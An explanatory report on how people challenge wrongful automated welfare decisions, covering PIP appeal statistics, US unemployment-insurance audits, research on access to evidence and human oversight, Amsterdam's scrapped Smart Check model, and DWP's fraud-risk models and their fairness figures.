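DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025, all after an assessment, and counts the reviews and appeals up to March 2026.

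| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Claimant asked for an internal review | 20% of decisions |
| DWP changed the award at internal review | 16% of completed reviews |
| Claimant appealed | 7% of decisions |
| DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% of appeals |
| Tribunal found for the claimant | 65% of cases decided at a hearing |
| Tribunal found for the claimant, as a share of all decisions | 3% |

The 65 per cent and the 3 per cent count the same wins, and neither is the error rate. The higher figure doesn't show that DWP gets most decisions wrong, nor does the lower one show that it hardly ever does. The gap is even wider for people whose existing awards DWP had reviewed. They won 80 per cent of hearings, but those wins amounted to 1 per cent of all award reviews.

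Roughly 7 per cent of initial decisions were changed at internal review, before a hearing or at a hearing, though some people may be counted twice. If every change corrected a mistake, at least 7 per cent of the decisions were wrong. The published appeal statistics cannot show whether the true share was higher, because nobody checked the decisions that claimants did not challenge. Challenge corrected about 70 per cent of the errors if 10 per cent of decisions were wrong, but less than a quarter if 30 per cent were.

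As in Michigan, people with a good case are more likely than others to reach a hearing. A tribunal may also hear evidence that the case manager did not have, or take a different view of how much help someone needs, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the case manager misread the file.

Only 34 per cent of completed internal reviews led to an appeal, although 84 per cent had left the award unchanged. Many of those who did not appeal probably had weaker cases than those who did, but some would probably still have won.

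### What random audits add in the United States

American unemployment insurance has a regular check on refusals that nobody has challenged, which the British figures lack. Each year the US Department of Labor reviews random samples of every state's denied claims, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project. The department's investigators use the existing file but also conduct new interviews and collect new data. This is close to the audit with outside evidence that would have uncovered Marta's 600.

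The states run their own systems, so the degree of automation varies. Software can check whether someone's recorded wages reach a threshold, but deciding whether a worker had good cause to quit requires judgement. The audits group denials by reason and do not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

The national results for 2023 were:

| Reason for denial | Denials that were wrong | Wrong denials already resolved | Wrong denials that normal procedure could not detect |
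|---|---|---|---|
| Too little in past wages or hours | 11.3% | 13.1% | 44.7% |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 2.2% | 20.7% |
| Other conditions, such as searching for work | 12.9% | 10.5% | 37.6% |

"Already resolved" means that the state agency had corrected the error before the auditors selected the case or finished reviewing it. The auditors sample denials that agencies have already issued, so these percentages exclude errors that a review gate caught earlier. They are therefore roughly comparable with u × a × s, which is 9 per cent in the invented example. The comparison is rough because agencies may have corrected some denials without a challenge, and some people may have won appeals after the audit.

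The audit estimated that states wrongly issued about 590,000 denials in 2023 for insufficient wages or for the "other conditions" in the table, and had resolved about 66,000 of them by the time of the audit. Some of the remaining denials did not cost the worker any money, because the worker was ineligible for another reason.

The last column shows why an agency can't rely on a better review gate alone. In almost half of the wrong denials over wages, staff had followed the procedure correctly and still could not have detected the error. O'Rourke gives the example of an employer who reports too little pay or misclassifies an employee as a contractor, so that the wages never reach the record. Marta's employer made the opposite mistake, but an official looking at the record couldn't detect that either. By contrast, in half of the wrong denials over how a job ended, the agency had identified the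 issue and then taken the wrong action, so better evidence alone might not have helped.

These audits also show that appeal results can be a misleading measure of error. In State of Oregon (2026), a monthly return to the federal government, claimants won 444 of 1,469 first-level appeals, or 30 per cent, the same share as in the state's return for November 2025. According to the California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Lower Authority Effect on Appellant Interest* (2026), claimants won 51 per cent of 12,689 appeals over overpayment debts in the second half of 2025. Those rates are well above the 11 to 13 per cent that random audits found nationally, though they cover individual states and, in California, debts instead of denials.

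The audits also provide a cleaner comparison. In some denials, the state had already recalculated the worker's past wages before the auditors arrived, without considering a different period of earnings. Of these denials, 56 per cent were wrong, compared with 6 per cent of those with no recalculation. O'Rourke suggests that recalculation happens mainly in difficult cases, including those where a worker has noticed missing wages. Anyone who saw only the recalculated cases would think the error rate for wage denials was five times its true level.

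### Why people with a good case don't get a correction

People can be refused for missing one deadline, and the refusal can become final if they miss the deadline to challenge it. In July 2021, 63 per cent of PIP internal reviews changed the award, compared with an average of 28 per cent over the past five years, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment statistics to July 2021*. DWP attributes the jump mainly to people who had not returned a form and were automatically refused after a change to the time allowed. Many of those who objected got the refusal changed, but the figures can't show how many others accepted it as final.

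In Georgia, the state could not pay more than a quarter of the wrongly denied claims that federal auditors found in 2023. O'Rourke thinks the likely cause is state rules that make a decision final after a certain time, so even a proven mistake can be found too late to correct.

Unemployed workers who appeal and win may still go unpaid. The state pays them only for the weeks they have claimed, so they have to keep filing weekly claims while it is telling them that they are ineligible. O'Rourke warns that workers may not realise this. In Massachusetts, more than 8 per cent of the errors in denials over how a job ended concerned workers who were owed nothing because they had not claimed the weeks.

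Waiting also deters people who need the money now. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that British benefit appeals closed between April and June 2026 took an average of 37 weeks. About 129,000 cases were still open, 63 per cent more than a year earlier, although the count may be roughly 5,000 too high.

Many appellants also have no adviser. In Northern Ireland, in the year to March 2026, no representative was involved in 60 of 74 appeals over Attendance Allowance (a benefit for older people who need care), 24 of 37 over Carer's Allowance and 20 of 22 over Child Benefit (Law Centre NI, 2026). Other people may have given up before appealing because they had nobody to ask.

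The effects of fear, language and debt collection are harder to measure, because appeal statistics leave out people who are too frightened to reply, can't read the letter, or start repaying a disputed debt because the agency is already taking money from their benefits. There are many accounts of such distress from Robodebt, but they don't show how much each obstacle reduces appeals. Californians won half of their overpayment appeals, so some of those who paid without appealing probably owed nothing either.

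### What would clearer letters or more help achieve?

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) says that unclear forms and messages contribute to wrong denials and overpayments, because people answer more accurately when they understand the question. It does not estimate the size of the effect.

Agencies often make errors in handling refusals. The *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), circulated by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), gives a national error rate of 36 per cent for sampled refusals and other negative decisions in food assistance between October 2025 and February 2026. That figure counts faulty notices and procedures as well as wrong outcomes, so it measures neither u nor the share of people wrongly refused.

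The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from a change in how DWP conducted internal reviews. In 2019, its staff began asking PIP claimants for more written or oral evidence where they thought it appropriate. The share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. DWP links the rise to the new approach, but there was no comparison group, and other things may have changed during the year.

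If a similar telephone call raised s by 16 points in the invented example, challenge would correct about 9 wrong decisions in 100 instead of 7. If a letter or an adviser raised take-up by 16 points instead, challenge would correct about 12. The call helps only people who have already asked for a review, and in the example only 12 of the 80 people who need a review have asked for one.

Neither the British nor the American figures come from a randomised trial of clearer letters or legal help, so they don't measure the effect of either. Comparing the success rates of people with and without a representative would not isolate the effect of legal help, because advisers tend to take the cases they expect to win.

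### Access to evidence and success in court

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that access to evidence matters more to a challenge than explanations do. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can understand the decision and still have no way to check the score.

Stewart gathered 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system, and whether they succeeded. Success meant a judgment or court order in their favour, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars. Among the 120 resolved cases, challengers with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 per cent), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11.

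The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access succeeded 92 to 94 per cent of the time whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

The figures do not show that access to the documents raises the chance of winning from 9 to 93 per cent, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Challengers may drop a case when the documents reveal nothing wrong, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain the documents and to win.

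The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. But a specific claim is more likely to succeed however the challengers arrived at it. Stewart also coded every case alone. The access ratings were consistent, with 47 of 50 cases rated the same on a second reading two weeks later, but another coder might have drawn the lines elsewhere.

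In some cases, success meant getting the evidence itself. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet, for example, was about getting a proper explanation. Stewart codes it as a success with full access, although the company had sent her nothing more after the first ruling in her favour.

The evidence on public benefits is especially thin. Stewart's list contains 30 public benefits cases, of which 23 are resolved. Challengers with access succeeded in all 20 of their cases, and those without succeeded in 1 of 3. The comparison therefore depends on the three cases without access: a failed challenge to Indiana's welfare automation, a failed challenge to India's biometric identity system, and California's reversal, after a public outcry, of mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

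Several of the 30 cases have little to do with claimants. In one, the state of Indiana sued its supplier, IBM. Two concern the British Post Office's accounting software, and others concern school exam grades and visa applications.

Some of the welfare cases can be compared with what courts, inquiries and researchers recorded about them:

| Case | Stewart's entry | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud software | Full access, success, 20 million dollars | The settlement figure matches |
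| Robodebt | Full access, success, citing the 2023 Royal Commission | The government had already conceded in 2019 that averaging was unlawful |
| Arkansas home care | Full access, success | Lawyers did obtain the formula, but the state court struck down the rule for lack of public consultation |
| Polish job profiling | Partial access, success, with a ruling in 2019 and abolition that December | The constitutional court ruled in 2018, and the government abolished profiling in June 2019 |

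Only the Michigan entry is straightforward. In Australia, most of the evidence came out after the scheme had lost its legal basis. In Arkansas, the evidence exposed serious errors but did not decide the case.

The paper is also inconsistent. Its text describes challengers to Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as having lost despite access to evidence, while its case list codes all three as having no access. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in the main results, 13 in the test of explanations and 14 in the case list. Using 14 would lower the success rate without access from 9 to 7 per cent, so these slips hardly affect the contrast. Selection is a far more serious weakness, and because of it the paper can't provide a value for s.

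Stewart's distinction between an explanation and evidence is still useful. It leads to a proposal, much like Huang and Grote's, to let people test a system by changing the inputs up to 50 times and use any suspicious result in an appeal.

Stewart argues that the cost would be manageable, noting that Americans file about 8 million disputes over their credit reports a year, equal to 4 per cent of consumers who use credit. Low take-up would keep the proposal cheap, but it would also leave most errors uncorrected, which is why a is such a weak point in the formula.

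### Appeals written with AI

A language model can turn a few notes and a refusal letter into an appeal within a minute, which might remove one of the reasons people give up. There is little evidence so far about how often benefit claimants use language models to appeal or whether doing so helps them win. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, a study of private American health insurance by a health policy organisation, says only that AI tools may help patients and their doctors to appeal. Such appeals could become much more common, since patients took only about 4 per cent of the denials that insurers upheld in 2024 to an outside reviewer.

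British benefit appeals rose by 55 per cent in a year, to 46,000 between April and June 2026. The tribunal figures do not record how people wrote their appeals, so we cannot tell from them whether AI contributed to the rise. Two more ordinary changes would have increased appeals even if nobody had used AI. DWP completed 42 per cent more PIP internal reviews in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier, and the share of new PIP claims that led to an award fell from 43 to 37 per cent.

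Agencies are automating their side too. In the presentation *National Office Appeals Updates*, Sukhram, the US Labor Department's lead official for unemployment appeals, mentions states' use of software that carries out routine office tasks.

In the invented example, doubling take-up from 25 to 50 per cent would raise the number of decisions corrected through challenge from 7 in 100 to 14. AI might also raise u, if Marta pasted in her letter and asked what to check. But if the letter left out the 1,900 figure, AI could not supply it. An appeal that cited a rule that doesn't exist might also damage a good case.

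Easier appeals would also attract more people whose refusals were correct. The published success rate could then fall while the number of corrected mistakes rose, and an agency might wrongly conclude from the lower rate that its decisions had improved. The extra appeals would add to the growing backlog at British tribunals, which received 46,000 benefit cases in those three months and closed 31,000.

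## Can institutional checks do what individual review cannot?

If software wrongly refuses a thousand claims for the same reason, an agency can wait for complaints or look for the cause itself. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* for "institutional oversight", in which governments check the system as a whole, starting before it decides any claims.

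### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about disputed American risk tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all other relevant information.

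Green then argues that people can't do these things reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion follow some wrong advice and override a lot of good advice. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green also gives a structural reason. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

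Green argues that requiring human review does harm if reviewers don't catch errors, because it makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use risk scores in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because he would have received it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to do that.

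Green therefore proposes that an agency publish a report justifying its system. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the software was accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision did not depend heavily on discretion. If officials were to review the outputs, the agency would have to test whether they could do so, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

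The income limit that cost Marta her benefit would probably pass an institutional check, because it needs little discretion and the formula is right. Green counts poor data against a system, but the agency would discover the payroll problem only if it compared the wage register with some pay slips.

### How the argument has held up

British and EU law have since made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. But Green's complaint about definitions still applies, because neither specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

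The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too strong. It fits most of the American bail judges and the caseworkers misled by wrong chatbot suggestions, but not the few judges who beat the algorithm or the Allegheny hotline workers, whose success Green acknowledges. The structural reason also applies much better to predictions than to records. An official who has Marta's pay slip has better information about the 600 than the computer does, so checking the computer is the easier job.

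Elsewhere in the paper, Green calls the limits of human oversight an open empirical question, which fits the evidence better. Either way, an agency should have to show whether its reviewers catch errors, because some reviewers do and many don't.

It is harder to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Officials do cite human reviewers when they defend disputed software, as Australian officials did when they called aged-care delegates a "check and balance". But this doesn't show that agencies would have abandoned the software without that justification. Robodebt often raised debts with no human review, so its defenders did without this justification.

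Public approval is the least tested part of the proposal, and there are reasons to doubt its value. The Dutch legislature passed the rigid childcare benefit law. Arkansas could have consulted the public and still kept its home-care formula. Most voters don't claim the benefit being decided, and British non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept decisions by AI. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends treating affected groups as rights holders and giving them a group right to contest AI systems. That would give claimants more than a minority vote, though someone would still have to decide who speaks for them.

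### A right that does not depend on error rates

American proposals for regulating AI mostly concern whole systems. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should also have an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. They treat the ability to challenge a significant decision as a basic part of the rule of law.

An audit measures error rates across many cases, but a legal entitlement belongs to an individual. An agency that cut its wrongful refusals from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would have done very well, but it would still owe Marta her benefit if she were among those wrongly refused. Likewise, the Australian jobseekers had a right to a proper decision, whatever its result. Few people appeal, which is a good reason not to rely on appeals to find errors, but it doesn't justify abolishing the right to appeal.

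Green doesn't want to remove human review either, so the two positions are compatible. They would conflict mainly if an agency had to choose between funding more auditors and funding more appeal staff, or if it cited a right of appeal as a reason to launch an untested system.

### Why Amsterdam gave up its fraud model

Amsterdam came close to doing what Green asks of an agency before launch. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out social assistance applications that needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past cases. An employee then checked the applications it selected. The city analysed the model for bias before the pilot and promised to decide afterwards whether this way of working was better for its residents.

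Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and their account appears on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The city found biased results in testing and revised the model. When it then ran the model on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, and scrapped it. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, published in a commentator's newsletter, Mark, reports that the model first singled out migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women.

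No individual reviewer, however careful, could have found this. An employee who opens a woman's application can judge whether it needs investigating, but can't see how often the model passes over similar applications from men. Finding this kind of error takes an institutional check that counts both the selected and the unselected applications.

The pilot also shows a weakness in asking for public approval before launch. If residents had voted on the revised model's test results, they might well have approved it, because the remaining problems appeared only with live applications. Approval would need to be provisional, with another vote after the pilot.

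Amsterdam's decision depended on the city's willingness to stop after spending a great deal of time and money. It also left the previous way of choosing applications in place, and the officials who replace the biased model may also be biased. Measuring patterns across groups, as the pilot did, would not correct a wrong wage record in one person's file.

### Britain's fraud model and its fairness figures

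Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using a fraud-risk model despite finding disparities. The machine-learning model scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which help applicants cover bills before their first payment. An official decides the requests scored as high-risk.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, describes unusually good precautions against automation bias. Officials don't see the score or know that the model selected a request, and some requests in their queue were chosen at random. This keeps them from deferring to the score, though they may still assume that a request has reached them for a reason.

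The assessment compares how often the model flagged each group's requests with how often officials then refused them. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged by the model | Refused by an official once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
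| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 much more often and was right about them less often. If officials had refused 30 per cent of flagged requests from people aged 35 to 44, they would have refused about 17 per cent of those from the older group, and an older applicant would have been 3.3 times as likely as a younger one to be flagged and then approved. The model's flagging rate was 49 times as high for people over 65, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

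The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags were right about as often for both groups. As a result, it sent more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals' acceptable requests for checking, even though the similar accuracy of its flags can seem fair.

DWP counts a flag as correct when an official refuses the request. If officials are wrongly suspicious of foreign applicants, the analysis will count their wrongful refusals of flagged requests as correct flags. The institutional check therefore depends on the individual review it is supposed to check. DWP could test whether officials' decisions are correct by having a second team investigate a sample of refusals and approvals using outside evidence.

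The department could not measure disparities by race, sex or disability because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. It concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. It described the human decision as the ultimate safeguard, which is the kind of reassurance Green warns about. But the department had a good argument that the harm was small, since flagged requests that officials approved took a median of only one day longer.

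Outside pressure brought much of this into the open. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information rules to obtain an earlier analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP promised to publish its bias analyses after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, also looked into the nationality figures. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the watchdog took no further action, partly because of classified evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether that decision was justified.

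The model's benefits were small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's top official, told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud, but a tool can meet that standard and still find very little. Green's procedure would have required a justification before launch, but Parliament received these savings figures only after several years of use.

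### The 2026 test on Universal Credit reviews

DWP is now testing a model on a much larger task, choosing claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount, and Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they can find an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported the test in November 2026 and said that staff would make all the decisions.

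*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) provides a baseline for the test. It found that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, which was lower than DWP expected. Raising that to 30 per cent would be a considerable improvement, but 70 of every 100 people the new model selected would still be reviewed when their claims were correct. The department would also need to break the figures down by group, because a model can find more errors overall while sending one group through many unnecessary reviews, as the advances model did with older people.

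Figures of this kind are still hard to get. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This does not rule out indirect referral, because a model can select a claim for a review that then uncovers suspected fraud.

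### Who uses a register of algorithms?

A public register describes the systems an agency uses, their purpose and their data. Britain created its standard for such records in 2021. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 entries by April 2026, only nine of them published before 2025. Central government guidance now requires the records, though no law does.

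The quality of the register's entries varies. In its entry for the advances model, DWP withholds information in 17 fields, including how much data the model uses and how the department collects and shares it. DWP believes the details could help fraudsters. That may be true of some fields, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that nobody outside the department can easily test the claim. Someone refused a document under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to a regulator, but the register has no equivalent route.

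Nobody appears to have published figures on how many claimants consult these registers, or whether an entry has ever helped someone overturn a decision. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since some of the homeowners interviewed about holiday rentals said they would not normally have read the sheet based on Amsterdam's register. Marta would learn from a register entry that the agency uses wage data, but not that her own file contains the figure 1,900.

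Journalists and campaigners do use registers. Trendall and the Public Law Project, for example, criticised gaps in DWP's entry. But even for experts, a register is mostly a starting point. The reporters who investigated Smart Check had to file a public records request to get versions of the model and data on how it had treated real applicants. A register would be more useful if it included error rates, audit results and the number of decisions reversed, and if each notice named the system involved so that an adviser could look it up.

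### From one successful challenge to many corrections

Audits and individual challenges find different errors. Suppose a payroll fault like the one in Marta's case affects one refusal in 1,000. A random audit of 200 refusals would have about an 18 per cent chance of including such a case, but Marta can identify the fault with one pay slip. As Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, challenging a single decision can uncover a systemic error.

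To make use of her challenge, the agency would have to record why it reversed the refusal, for example "employer reported one-off payment as monthly income" rather than just "appeal allowed". It could then search for other refusals based on data from the same employer or payroll software, and for claimants whose recorded income jumped for one month and fell back. Staff would check those cases and pay anyone wrongly refused, without waiting for them to complain.

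This could correct many more errors. In the earlier invented example, officials and individual challenges together corrected about 27 of 100 wrong refusals, leaving 73. If half of those 73 had the same cause as an error exposed by a successful challenge, and the agency's search found 80 per cent of them, it would correct another 29. That would bring the total to 56 without more people having to challenge. The method would find few errors that have no common cause, such as a clerk's typing mistake.

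Agencies have carried out parts of this process, usually under pressure:

| Step | Where it has happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the causes of reversals | Michigan sorted reversed fraud findings by cause | It did so only after the scandal |
| Looking for similar cases | DWP ran an agency-wide exercise after a 2019 Supreme Court judgment on PIP | It took until November 2025 |
| Correcting cases without a challenge | Michigan re-examined findings against people who had not appealed | Some had waited for years |
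| Stopping the system | Michigan ended automatic fraud findings, and Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check | Neither had announced an error rate that would trigger a stop |

Finding a pattern of errors does not guarantee a quick correction. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of a letter from MPs, reports that an independent review in November 2025 found 86,900 British carers with outstanding overpayment debts caused by systemic faults at the Department for Work and Pensions rather than their own mistakes. In February 2026, the MPs were still complaining about how the department was handling these debts and how slowly it was changing.

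No welfare agency appears to have committed in advance to suspending a system if its error rate exceeds a fixed limit. An agency would have to estimate the rate from random audits, and sampling error could make it disputable whether the system had exceeded the limit. If the limit were 5 per cent and auditors found 14 wrong decisions in a sample of 200, the estimate would be 7 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent. The agency would have to decide beforehand whether to suspend the system in such a case or take a larger sample first.

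Switching everything off could also hurt people who depend on fast payments. The agency could instead let the software keep approving claims while officials decide the claims it would refuse. That would protect people like Marta only if those officials checked the evidence behind the wage figure, so the agency would need enough staff ready to do those checks.

A rule that one reversal triggers a wider search also gives the agency a reason to avoid the reversal or disguise its cause. For example, the Australian department cancelled one woman's Robodebt debt before the Federal Court could rule on it. Tribunals and agencies could send the reasons for every reversal and settlement to an independent auditor or ombudsman who could order a search for similar cases. The department could still have cancelled that woman's debt early, but the auditor would have known about the income averaging behind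 it.
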